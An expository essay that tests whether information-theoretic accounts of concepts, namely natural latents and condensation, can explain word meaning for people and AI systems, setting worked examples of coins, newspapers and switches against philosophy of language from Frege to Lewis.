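# Whether formal models of concept formation can explain what words mean, for people and for AI systems

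## What would a theory of word meaning have to explain?

A theory of word meaning has to explain how words come to stand for things, and what it takes for two people to mean the same thing by a word. Philosophers have argued about this at least since Plato. More recently, a few researchers have approached it through probability theory. They start from concepts, the units of thought that are used to sort or describe things and that words can express. They treat a concept as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that a mind posits to explain what it observes.

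John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI safety, call their version natural latents. Sam Eisenstat has a related theory called condensation. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) writes that both theories aim to give a clear picture of how to posit latent variables. Both also come with theorems about when two minds must posit the same ones. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when this happens for humans from different cultures, and for a human and an AI system. They include the AI system because researchers who study the insides of neural networks want to translate what they find into human concepts, and nobody has a precise account of what a human concept is.

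It is tempting to think that such theorems would also explain what words mean. Whether they do depends on what there is to explain.

### What words mean, and why they mean it

A dictionary defines "bachelor" as an unmarried man, but it doesn't explain why the word has that meaning rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) lists some candidate explanations: how speakers coordinate with one another, the word's history, or English speakers' beliefs about it.

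The American philosopher David Lewis insisted on keeping two questions apart. One is how to describe a language as an abstract system that pairs symbols with aspects of the world. The other is which psychological and social facts make a particular system the language of a particular population. "Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics," he wrote in *General Semantics* (1970). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) draws an analogy with table manners. An anthropologist can record a distant community's rules about who may reach for what and when, but explaining how any set of rules comes to be the etiquette of any group is a different job.

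Philosophers distinguish a semantic theory, which lists what words mean, from a metasemantic theory, which explains what fixes those meanings. Latent variables might provide the explanation.

Philosophers have proposed several competing theories of what gives words their meaning, and they are not close to agreeing on one. Lewis himself thought that conventions fix meaning: members of a community mostly utter a sentence only when they believe a certain thing, and mostly come to believe that thing when they hear it. Paul Grice appealed to what speakers intend their audience to believe. Saul Kripke traced a name back through a chain of speakers to the occasion when somebody introduced it. For Donald Davidson, the right interpretation of people's words is the one that makes most of what they say true. Others look to the rules that govern how people use a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy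 describes two approaches, both due to Lewis, as perhaps the most widely held.

An account based on latent variables is one of the theories on which words get their meanings from something in the mind. On any such theory, a theorist who wants to explain meaning fully must also explain what gives the mental state behind a word like "dog" its own content.

### Sense and reference

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or kind in the world that it stands for. In 1892, the German logician Gottlob Frege gave the standard reason for thinking that meaning involves more than reference.

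"The morning star" names the bright object that appears before sunrise, and "the evening star" names the one that appears after sunset. Both names refer to the planet Venus. Anyone can tell that "The morning star is the morning star" is true without looking at the sky, but it took astronomy to discover that "The morning star is the evening star" is true. The two sentences differ only in that one name replaces another with the same reference, so they would mean the same thing if meaning were only reference. Frege concluded that an expression has a sense as well as a reference. The sense is, roughly, the way the expression presents the thing it refers to.

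General words raise the same problem. W. V. O. Quine's example uses two invented nouns, "cordate" for an animal with a heart and "renate" for an animal with kidneys. Suppose that every animal with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa. The two nouns then apply to the same animals, but "all cordates are cordates" is trivially true, while "all cordates are renates" states a zoological fact. John may believe the first sentence and have no opinion about the second.

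One response is to consider possible animals as well as actual ones. There could have been a creature with a heart and no kidneys, so the two nouns would apply to different things in some possible circumstances. Lewis built his semantics on this idea, but he saw that it doesn't capture every difference in meaning. Every tautology is true in every possible circumstance, and he thought it absurd to say that all tautologies mean the same thing.

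### A coin of unknown bias

A single coin can illustrate the probability theory behind the new accounts. Carol, a character in Wentworth and Lorell's paper, is about to flip a coin that may be biased. She considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely.

The flips are observables, variables whose values Carol can measure or learn from someone else. The bias is a latent variable, one she never sees but posits because it explains a pattern in the flips.

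Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a variable, on average, in bits. For a variable $X$ it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x).$$

One bit is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely outcomes. Carol has no reason to expect heads over tails, so for her the next flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If she knew the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy would be 0.47 bits.

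Conditional entropy, written $H(Y|X)$, is the average uncertainty that remains about $Y$ once one knows $X$. Say Carol flips once and gets heads. A coin that has just landed heads probably leans that way, and with her starting assumptions the chance of a second head works out at two thirds. Her uncertainty about the second flip has dropped from 1 bit to 0.92. (A first tail would have had the same effect in the other direction.)

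Now let somebody tell her the exact bias. Averaged over all the biases the coin might have, her uncertainty about the second flip comes down to 0.72 bits. If she then also learns how the first flip landed, it stays at 0.72. The first flip was informative about the second only because it was informative about the bias, and once she has the bias there is nothing left for it to add. This is conditional independence. The flips $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the bias $\Lambda$, which in symbols is

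$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

A thousand flips are much better evidence about a coin's bias than one flip. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before she sees any flips, her uncertainty about which side won the first batch is about 1 bit. Given the second batch, it falls to 0.058 bits. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, and roughly 6% of possible coins are that close to one half. For those coins, either side could easily have won the first batch.

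Suppose Carol sees only the first batch and a friend sees only the second. They share no data, yet they will disagree about the winning side less than one time in fifty, because each batch carries information about the coin. This is why latent variables look promising as a basis for shared meaning.

The same arithmetic cannot distinguish the meanings of Quine's two nouns. If a zoologist is certain that all and only animals with hearts have kidneys, then for that zoologist the entropy of "has kidneys" given "has a heart" is zero, and so is the entropy of "has a heart" given "has kidneys". The zoologist still knows that the two nouns differ in meaning, so whatever Frege's sense is, conditional entropy alone does not measure it.

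### The hypothesis

The proposal to test is that a word means what it does because its users have attached it to a latent variable they share.

In the discussion under *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, a 2024 post by Wentworth and Lorell, Steven Byrnes described how a child learns the term "teddy bear". The child sees several teddy bears and forms a latent variable for them before having a word for it. Later somebody points at one and says "that's called a teddy bear", and the child ties the sound to the existing variable. Wentworth agreed. The post itself describes what happens when Alice hears that the fox jumped. Her brain turns the words into values of variables in her model of the world, and something similar happens in Bob's brain if he is listening too. On this view, the meaning of the words is the mental content that matches between Alice and Bob.

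The hypothesis is stronger than the claim that people have concepts in common. Another commenter on *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* complained that the post conflated three sets of very different sizes: the concepts people have, the subset they could communicate to one another, and the subset of those that have a settled word in the language. The complaint seems right. Everyone in a family may recognise the smell of their own hallway, but there is no noun for it. So even a perfect theorem about which latent variables people share would not explain which ones get words, or how a word comes to mean one of them and not a similar one.

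### Five tests

Lewis sensibly suggested that to work out what a meaning is, we should first ask what a meaning does and then look for something that does that. To be a word's meaning, a latent variable would have to do at least five things.

A theory of word meaning would have to explain how children can often get the meaning of a new word roughly right after a handful of examples, sometimes after one. A few examples carry very little information, so Wentworth and Lorell infer that nearly all the narrowing of possible meanings happens before the child hears the word. The theory would then have to identify the candidate meanings that remain and explain why there are so few.

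A theory of word meaning would also have to explain agreement. Two people who learned "dog" from different dogs can usually talk to each other about dogs. But if each has tied the word to a variable in a private model of the world, it is not obvious what would count as agreement, because the two models may have quite different internal parts, much as two programs can produce the same output by different steps. The theorems about natural latents address this problem directly.

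Reference is harder to explain. Some linguists of the 1960s explained the meaning of a sentence by translating it into strings of "semantic markers", an artificial vocabulary that Lewis called Markerese. He objected that someone could know the Markerese translation of an English sentence, just as they could know its Latin translation, without knowing under what conditions the sentence would be true. The same objection applies to latent variables. Saying that "dog" goes with variable 4,017 in Alice's head only translates the word into another vocabulary, unless something connects that variable with dogs. Externalists, who hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, doubt that anything inside Alice's head could make that connection by itself.

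A theory also has to allow for mistakes. A driver who sees a fox on a dark road and says "dog" has said something false, but said it because the fox activated the driver's dog concept. If the concept stood for whatever activates it, it would stand for both dogs and badly lit foxes, and the driver would have been right. So what a speaker is disposed to apply a word to must differ from what the word is true of, and the theory has to explain where that difference comes from.

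Finally, a theory of word meaning has to explain how meanings combine. People understand sentences they have never met before. Frege's explanation, which most semantic theories still follow, was that people build the sense of a sentence from parts that correspond to its words. Lewis worked out in detail how this could work. In his toy grammar, "Porky" is a name, "grunts" takes a name and makes a sentence, and "piggishly" takes a verb phrase and makes another verb phrase. The meanings combine in parallel with the grammar. A theory of latent variables needs a similar way to get from the variables for "yellow" and "pig" to the meaning of "yellow pig". It also has to explain "every", which does not seem to name a hidden quantity.

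Most of these demands have a precedent in the five conditions that Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, set on any theory of concepts. Stainton and Viger (2000) summarise them in *Review Essay*. Things must fall under concepts, concepts must combine into thoughts, people must learn many of them, and different people must be able to share them. The remaining condition is that concepts are particular items in the mind. Anyone who identifies concepts with variables in a person's model already accepts this condition, so it does little to test the hypothesis. The requirement that mistakes be possible is more demanding, and it is easy to overlook in a theory that is mainly about prediction.

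A theory could do well on learning and agreement but badly on the rest. Explaining how people come to have matching concepts would be an achievement, but the theory would still not explain what their words are about.

Understanding is a further question, because a word can have a meaning that its user does not grasp. Someone who asks a pharmacist for ibuprofen without knowing what kind of substance it is has still asked for ibuprofen. Paul Horwich, who thinks that patterns of use fix meaning, suggested that people who know little biology can mean dog by "dog" as long as they use the word in nearly the way experts do and are disposed to defer to them. Speaks (2019), in *Notes to Theories of Meaning*, finds even this too demanding, because a person might refuse to defer out of obstinacy or a dislike of experts and still mean dog. If that is right, showing that an AI system's word "dog" refers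 to dogs would not settle whether the system understands the word.

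## When must two minds arrive at the same concept?

Carol and her friend agreed about the coin because both of them modelled it as having a bias. The friend could have made exactly the same forecasts without any such variable, just by keeping a running tally. The chance that the next flip lands heads is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of flips so far plus two. Quine saw the general problem that two models can make all the same predictions and still have quite different internal structures.

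The natural abstraction hypothesis is Wentworth's conjecture that most human concepts are summaries of parts of the world, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on roughly the same summaries. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, slides on the Topos Institute's site, Wentworth proposes that each summary keeps the information about one chunk of the world that matters far away from it. For example, a pedestrian needs to know where a bus is and how fast it is moving, but not how worn its seats are.

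That is an empirical claim about minds and the world. The theorems about natural latents are narrower, giving conditions under which one mind's concept must be recoverable from another's.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two newspapers each report which of two evenly matched teams won last night's match, and each also prints the result of a coin flip in its own newsroom. Call their contents $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each contains two bits of information, and one of them, the winner, appears in both.

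Alice and Bob read both newspapers. Wentworth and Lorell treat them as Bayesian agents, who assign probabilities to whatever they are unsure of and update them by the rules of probability. Alice's model $M^A$ contains the observables and a latent variable $\Lambda^A$, and Bob's model $M^B$ contains the same observables and a latent variable $\Lambda^B$. The two models make the same predictions,

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid M^A) = P(x_1, x_2 \mid M^B),$$

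but their latent variables may be completely different.

A latent variable mediates between the newspapers if they are independent of each other once you know its value, just as Carol's flips were independent of each other once she knew the coin's bias.

A latent variable is redundant if a reader can work it out from either newspaper alone, so that for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

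A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The winner of the match is a natural latent because either newspaper reveals it, and once a reader knows it, neither newspaper helps to predict the other. The coin flip in the first newsroom satisfies neither condition. The full contents of the first newspaper mediate but are not redundant, because the second newspaper doesn't reveal the first newsroom's coin flip. A constant is trivially redundant but doesn't mediate.

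Real cases are rarely this clean, so each condition has an approximate form. The mutual information $I(X_1;X_2)$ is the number of bits by which learning $X_1$ reduces uncertainty about $X_2$. Mediation holds to within an error $\epsilon$ if

$$I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon,$$

meaning that the newspapers have at most $\epsilon$ bits left to tell about each other once $\Lambda$ is known. (Wentworth and Lorell use a more general measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which comes to the same thing for two observables.) Redundancy holds to within $\epsilon$ if $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$ are both at most $\epsilon$.

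### A mediator determines every redundant variable

Everything else follows from the theorem that if $\Lambda$ mediates between the observables and $\Lambda'$ is redundant, then anyone who knows $\Lambda$ can work out $\Lambda'$.

This is because the newspapers are independent once the value of $\Lambda$ is fixed, so $f_1(X_1)$ carries no information about $f_2(X_2)$. But because $\Lambda'$ is redundant, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are the same quantity. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so each value of $\Lambda$ leaves just one possible value for $\Lambda'$.

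The approximate version adds up the errors. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a short proof in terms of entropy, which for two observables yields

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

Carol's coin fits this pattern. The bias mediates exactly between her two batches of flips. The side that won the first batch is a function of that batch, and the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won. Wentworth and Lorell's simpler formula counts the larger redundancy error twice and gives a bound of 0.12 bits. They leave the tighter bound as an exercise.

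Now suppose that Alice's variable is a natural latent. It is redundant, so every mediator determines it and must contain at least the same information. Alice's variable is therefore the smallest mediator. Bob might track the winner along with the first newsroom's coin flip or the weather in Peru, but any variable that explains why the newspapers agree must include the winner. Alice's variable is also the largest redundant variable, because it is a mediator and therefore determines every other redundant variable.

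If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, his variable and Alice's determine each other, so they are isomorphic, or the same up to a change of labels. Alice may store a home win as 1 and Bob as 0, but a fixed rule converts between their labels.

These results also suggest why minds might form such variables. A system has a reason to pass on the smallest mediator if it must predict one thing from another through a narrow channel, and to track what many inputs reveal if it can't rely on any single one. Wentworth and Lorell offer both reasons as intuitions, not theorems. The natural abstraction hypothesis needs arguments like these, because a proof that two natural latents must match doesn't show that any mind uses one.

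### What Alice can guarantee about Bob

Alice can't look inside Bob's head, but she knows that he makes the same predictions about the newspapers as she does and that his latent variable, whatever it is, mediates between the newspapers. If her own variable also mediates between them, then by the translation theorem this is enough for her to be sure that Bob's variable determines hers if and only if hers is a natural latent.

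The "if" half is the minimality result. Variables from the two private models can be compared because Alice's variable is a function of the newspapers, which Bob also reads.

For the "only if" half, suppose that Bob has no concept of a winner and just memorises the first newspaper, so that $\Lambda^B = X_1$. This counts as a mediator because, once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ can't add any information about it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so $X_1$ alone must determine her variable. Bob could equally have memorised the second newspaper, so $X_2$ alone must also determine her variable. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition.

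Carol's friend with the tally is a Bob of this sort, who records the data and never posits a bias. The guarantee is impressive because it covers even such a mind, but that also makes the "only if" half less informative about people than it seems. Human beings don't memorise everything they see, and they have similar brains and needs, so they may well share many concepts that a perfect memoriser would lack. Speakers may still share the concept behind a word if it turns out not to be a natural latent, but this theorem doesn't guarantee that they do.

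The guarantee also runs in only one direction, since Bob's variable determines Alice's but may contain much more information. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to science. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory introduces latent variables that account for all the interactions between them. Any natural latent of the old theory over those two parts will then be a function of the new theory's variables, whatever else those variables contain. A physicist could therefore check, in principle, that a concept will carry over to the next theory without knowing what that theory will be.

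### When the newspapers make mistakes

Suppose each newspaper independently names the wrong winner one time in ten. Mediation still holds exactly, because the mistakes are independent once the true winner is known, but redundancy does not, because someone who reads one newspaper is 90% sure who won, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The theorem's bound adds the errors for the two newspapers, so it guarantees only that Bob's variable leaves at most 0.94 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. The winner was only one bit to begin with, so Alice has almost no guarantee.

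By the theory's own measure, a constant, which amounts to having no concept at all, is a better natural latent here than the winner of the match. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen consider constants in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). A constant satisfies redundancy perfectly, and its mediation error is the mutual information between the observables, which is 0.32 bits for these unreliable newspapers. Whether half a bit of error is small therefore depends on what a constant would achieve.

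Printing reports from more correspondents in each newspaper solves the problem. Suppose each correspondent independently gets the winner wrong one time in ten. The redundancy error falls to 0.14 bits with three correspondents per newspaper, 0.04 with five, and below 0.005 with nine. With nine, Bob's variable can leave at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the winner, while the error of a constant rises to 0.99 bits. The winner is then a very good natural latent, although each correspondent is as unreliable as before.

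Wentworth and Lorell do the same with 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other. Treating every roll as a separate observable gives poor bounds because the errors add up across observables.

The main physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. For two chunks of the gas some distance apart, redundancy holds because each chunk contains so many molecules that the temperature can be determined very precisely from their motions. A cubic millimetre of ordinary air has about $2.5 \times 10^{16}$ molecules, which is enough in principle to fix the temperature to within a few millionths of a degree. The collisions between molecules are chaotic, so once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one chunk provide almost no information about those in the other, which satisfies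 mediation.

The two observables can also be the same system at different times. A minute after someone stirs milk into tea, the swirls have changed unpredictably, but the amount of milk is the same, and you can work it out from either the earlier or the later state of the cup. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent wherever one part of a system persists and another gets thoroughly scrambled.

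### Exact natural latents are rare

An exact natural latent exists only if some fact can be determined with certainty from each observable and accounts for all the dependence between them. The original newspapers met this condition, but they wouldn't if they occasionally made mistakes.

Information theorists studied nearly the same problem in the 1970s. Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much two people could agree on with certainty if each saw only one observable. Their measure is the entropy of the largest variable that both people can compute. Aaron Wyner asked how much information it takes to explain the dependence between the observables completely. That measure is the smallest value of $I(X_1,X_2;W)$ for any variable $W$ that mediates exactly. As *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) sets out, the quantities always fall in the same order:

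$$C_{\text{Gács–Körner}} \le I(X_1;X_2) \le C_{\text{Wyner}}.$$

The same post shows that an exact natural latent exists precisely when all three are equal.

Three measures of how much two variables share usually give different values. A fair bit and a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time have 0.531 bits of mutual information, but explaining their dependence takes 0.873 bits. The Gács–Körner measure, which is the amount that two people who each see one of the bits could agree on with certainty, is zero. Every combination of values is possible, so neither person can rule out that the other sees something different. Even if a random bit replaces a perfect copy 1% of the time, the Gács–Körner measure drops from 1 bit to zero, while the mutual information drops from 1 bit to 0.955.

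Wentworth and Lorell accept that the interesting cases are approximate, so they prove their theorems with error terms. They also considered a looser kind of redundancy, which a reader illustrated in the discussion under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). Suppose a mirror fogs up and a person gets goose pimples at about the same temperature. Looking at either one gives you as much information about the temperature as looking at both, but you still don't know exactly what the temperature is. This makes the temperature a "stochastic" natural latent. The example also has a closely related "deterministic" natural latent, which is whether the temperature is on the foggy side of the threshold.

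The translation theorem requires deterministic natural latents, so it matters whether a good one exists whenever a good stochastic natural latent does. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in 2025 that it does, but Harwood and Gillen found a fatal flaw after about twenty hours of work. In August 2026, after about a month's work with AI models, Lorell published *Redux*, which gives a new proof in a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof shows that the total error of the best deterministic natural latent is at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Readers soon reduced the factor to 96 and extended the result to more than two observables.

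This settles the question in principle, but a factor of 96 is too large for most practical purposes. If a stochastic natural latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the result guarantees only that there is a deterministic one with an error below 0.96 bits. Numerical searches suggest that the true factor is close to 2, which would make the result much more useful.

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) takes a less hopeful view of approximation. It starts from an identity that holds for any latent variable and any two observables:

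$$I(\Lambda;X_2 \mid X_1) + I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2) = \big[I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2) - I(X_1;X_2)\big] + I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The terms on the left are the two redundancy errors, in the looser sense. Each measures what someone who has seen one observable could still learn about $\Lambda$ from the other. The bracket on the right is the information that $\Lambda$ carries beyond what the observables share, and the last term is the mediation error. A variable that mediates perfectly usually has to carry extra information, which then shows up as redundancy error.

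For two measurements that follow a joint bell curve with correlation $\rho$, a perfect mediator must have an average redundancy error of at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\rho)$ bits per observable. As the measurements become more alike, this minimum rises towards half a bit, and it drops to zero only when they are identical. Allowing some mediation error helps, but for nearly identical measurements the larger of the errors can't go below about a fifth of a bit. A die of unknown bias behaves similarly. If Alice and Bob see separate long runs of rolls, equal in length, then adding Bob's run to Alice's halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit of information however long the runs are.

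The post concludes that two observers with different views of the world never hold exactly the same concept. That is true of a quantity like the exact bias, but the mismatch can be minor. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.9999 share more than six bits, and the missing half bit concerns roughly the last digit of the estimate. Observers agree much more closely on concepts with a few sharply separated values, as in the example of the newspapers with nine correspondents. Most nouns seem closer to "the home team won" than to "the bias is 0.6137", but we should expect some mismatch at the edges of words like "warm" or "tall".

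### What Alice and Bob must already agree on

The theorems apply to two minds that already make the same predictions about the two observables in question, even if they disagree about other things. If Bob believes that the second newspaper invents its results, then the newspapers are independent in his model, so a constant mediates between them and he doesn't need the concept of a winner.

Small differences in prediction can also break the theorems, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, although small errors in mediation and redundancy do not. One way round this is to replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* notes that its proof still works almost unchanged. Alice and Bob then need the same data instead of matching probabilities, but people who learn the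 word "dog" from different dogs don't have the same data. A vet and a four-year-old make very different predictions about dogs, so the theory's best hope is that they agree closely on some pair of observables, such as barking behind a fence and what comes out when the gate opens.

The agents also have unlimited time to think. Bob's variable determines Alice's in the sense that a rule for converting one into the other exists, even if nobody could find it or carry it out. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, so the answer has zero entropy for an ideal Bayesian who knows the rules, though chess players don't know it. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible "in principle", and a theory of how people understand one another needs more than that.

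Finally, Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide what they see into observables. If we regroup the contents of the original newspapers by topic, one observable consists of both match reports and the other of both coin flips. These two observables are independent, so the only natural latent over them is a constant. The winner is a natural latent only for someone who divides the information by newspaper.

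Wentworth and Lorell state this as an assumption and say that they usually picture the observables as separate in space or time. That is reasonable for a gas if the pieces are large enough, since a single molecule reveals very little about the temperature. It is harder to apply to everyday objects. In the discussion under *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a reader objected that many concepts depend on how the parts of a thing fit together, so no single part reveals them. A co-author of the post agreed that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts, because nobody can recognise a dog from a single atom. Requiring only that all the atoms but one reveal the dog is too weak, since a person can still recognise it when much more than one atom is out of sight.

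The theorem needs only two suitable observables, so a defender can choose bigger pieces, such as a dog's head and its hindquarters, each of which reveals a dog. But it is hard to see how anyone could choose the pieces well without already having some idea of what a dog is.

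## What if concepts overlap and nest?

Every poodle is a dog and every dog is an animal, so anyone who knows those three words has concepts at three levels of generality. Other concepts, such as "pet" and "fish", overlap without nesting. A natural latent is a single variable that must be recoverable from each observable, so the definition allows neither nesting nor overlap.

Suppose that two local newspapers and a national one all report who won the match, and that each prints the result of its own coin flip as before. The local newspapers also report whether the town bridge is open, which is equally likely either way. There is no natural latent over the three newspapers. The winner alone doesn't explain why the local newspapers agree about the bridge. Including the bridge doesn't work either, because a reader of the national newspaper can't tell whether it is open. Alice could ignore the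 national newspaper and apply the theory to the local ones, but she would then get one variable with four values, covering the match and the bridge together, and no reason to think of them as separate facts.

Condensation, which Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, deals with systems of latent variables. Each variable may be relevant to only some of the observables.

### Notebooks at an information desk

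Demski explains the idea in *Condensation* with a story about an information desk. The manager knows every question visitors might ask and fills notebooks with what the clerks need to answer them. Tags on each notebook list the questions it helps answer. Visitors ask all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The clerks can follow any instructions perfectly, and it doesn't matter how long they take. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text they have to fetch.

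Suppose one question is about fluid flow and another is about animal populations, and both answers rely on differential equations, the mathematics of rates of change. If the manager explains differential equations in both notebooks, a clerk with both questions has to fetch the explanation twice. If the manager puts everything in one big notebook, a clerk with only the question about fluids also has to fetch the material on animals. A separate notebook on differential equations, with both tags, is better.

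Ordinary compression gives no reason to separate information like this. Alfred Harwood's introduction to the theory, also titled *Condensation* and published in November 2026, starts from this contrast. The joint entropy of several variables (their entropy when treated as one big variable) is a lower limit on the average length of a code for all of them. A code can get very close to that limit by mixing everything together, but then a reader has to unpack the whole file to learn one fact. The manager of the information desk wants short answers to every combination of questions, which favours notebooks that each have a subject.

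### Scoring a set of concepts

In the version with probabilities, the answers to the questions become the given variables $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, and the notebooks become latent variables. Each notebook's tags become the set of given variables that its latent variable contributes to. $\Lambda_S$ is the latent variable that contributes to exactly the given variables in the set $S$, so $\Lambda_{12}$ contributes to $X_1$ and $X_2$ but not to $X_3$. Many of these latent variables may be constants, which correspond to empty notebooks. The one requirement is that the latent variables contributing to each $X_i$ must together be enough to reconstruct it.

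For a set of questions $Q$, the simple score adds up the entropies of all the latent variables that contribute to anything in $Q$:

$$\sigma(Q) = \sum_{S \cap Q \neq \varnothing} H(\Lambda_S).$$

The score can't be lower than the joint entropy $H(X_Q)$ of the answers, because the clerk must be able to work out the answers from the notebooks.

The original two newspapers make a good test. They have 2 bits each but only 3 between them, because they share the winner. Here are the scores, in bits, of four ways to organise the information:

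| Arrangement | First newspaper | Second newspaper | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner in a shared variable, each coin flip in its own | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Everything in one shared variable | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Each whole newspaper in its own variable | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The first newspaper in a shared variable, the second coin flip in its own | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Lowest possible score | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Only the arrangement that separates the winner from the coin flips gets the lowest possible score every time. The fourth arrangement is that of the Bob who memorised the first newspaper. He counted as a valid mediator in the theory of natural latents, but here he needs an extra bit whenever somebody asks only about the second newspaper. Condensation therefore gives a reason to have the concept of a winner, whereas the theorems about natural latents cover only what follows if somebody has it.

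The three-newspaper example works equally well. One variable holds the winner and contributes to all three newspapers, another holds the bridge and contributes to the two local ones, and each coin flip has its own variable. Every set of questions then gets its lowest possible score, up to 5 bits for all three newspapers. The match and the bridge are now separate variables because a clerk with a question about the national newspaper needs only the match.

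The simple score is too harsh when a specific variable depends on a more general one. Suppose each newspaper prints the winner and one reader's letter, with no coin flip. After a home win the letter is equally likely to be cheerful or gloomy, and after a defeat it is always gloomy. The entropy of one newspaper is 1.5 bits, made up of 1 bit for the winner and an average of 0.5 for the letter, since its mood is uncertain only after a home win, which happens half the time. The simple score is 1.81 bits because it adds the letter's entropy without taking the result into account.

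As Demski points out, a clerk who fetches a notebook always fetches the more general ones above it too, so its author can rely on what they contain. Eisenstat's conditioned score takes this into account:

$$\chi(Q) = \sum_{S \cap Q \neq \varnothing} H(\Lambda_S \mid \Lambda_{\supset S}),$$

where $\Lambda_{\supset S}$ stands for all the latent variables that contribute to everything in $S$ and to something else as well. For the newspaper with the letter, this gives exactly 1.5 bits. A system is a perfect condensation if its conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every set of questions.

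### Two switches and a lamp

Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and is on only when the switches are in different positions (an exclusive-or, in logic). Each switch is independently equally likely to be up or down. The two switches and the lamp then have 1 bit of entropy each. Any pair has 2 bits, because knowing the state of one doesn't help you predict the other. All three together also have 2 bits, because any two determine the third.

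No perfect condensation of these three variables exists. For three givens, the joint entropies fix how much information a perfect system would have to put in the variable that contributes to all of them:

$$H(X_1)+H(X_2)+H(X_3)-H(X_1,X_2)-H(X_1,X_3)-H(X_2,X_3)+H(X_1,X_2,X_3).$$

This quantity is the interaction information. For the staircase it is $3 - 6 + 2 = -1$ bit, and no variable can have negative entropy.

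Four imperfect systems each use one more bit than necessary on one set of questions and are perfect otherwise. One stores the two switches and the lamp separately, so a question about all three takes 3 bits instead of 2. Another stores only the two switches and works out the lamp from them, so a question about the lamp alone takes 2 bits instead of 1. The other two each store the lamp and one switch and work out the other switch, so a question about that other switch alone takes 2 bits instead of 1.

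Which of the four systems is best depends on how often people ask each set of questions. With a perfect condensation this frequency makes no difference, which is one of the theory's attractions. Most people would say that the switches are basic and the lamp depends on them, but that system is the worst of the four for somebody who usually just wants to know if the lamp is on. People seem to take the ordinary view because they know what causes what, and entropies alone don't contain that information.

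### When two systems must match

Write $\Lambda_{[Q]}$ for all the latent variables that a clerk fetches to answer $Q$. The extra cost of an imperfect system then splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

$$\chi(Q) - H(X_Q) = \big[\chi(Q) - H(\Lambda_{[Q]})\big] + H(\Lambda_{[Q]} \mid X_Q).$$

The bracket measures how much the latent variables depend on one another in ways that the more general variables don't explain. Storing the staircase's switches and lamp separately makes the bracket 1 bit for a question about all three. The last term measures how uncertain someone who knows the answers would still be about the latent variables. Storing only the switches makes the last term 1 bit for a question about the lamp.

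A system is perfect when both parts are zero for every $Q$, which gives the conditions in Eisenstat's paper. Each given variable must reveal every latent variable that contributes to it. Each latent variable must also be independent of everything except the more specific variables below it, once one knows the more general variables above it. These conditions are closely related to redundancy and mediation. They allow concepts to overlap, but "pet" and "fish" would have to be independent once one knew everything that bears on both.

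Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same givens. Eisenstat proved that, for any set $S$ of givens, all of Alice's variables that contribute to everything in $S$ together determine Bob's corresponding variables exactly, and vice versa. For two newspapers, this follows from the earlier theorem about mediators. For larger sets of givens, the same argument works one step at a time.

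The theorem matches bundles, but the individual variables need not match. In the example of newspapers with letters, Alice's variable for the first newspaper might record whether its letter is gloomy. Bob's might record whether the letter fails to suit the result, by being gloomy after a home win or not gloomy after a defeat. Both systems are perfect, and each of these variables determines the other only when the winner is known. If Alice and Bob attach the word "glum" to these variables, they will agree after every home win and disagree after every defeat. So even with perfect condensation, two people may mean different things by the same word, though they will have the means to find out and translate.

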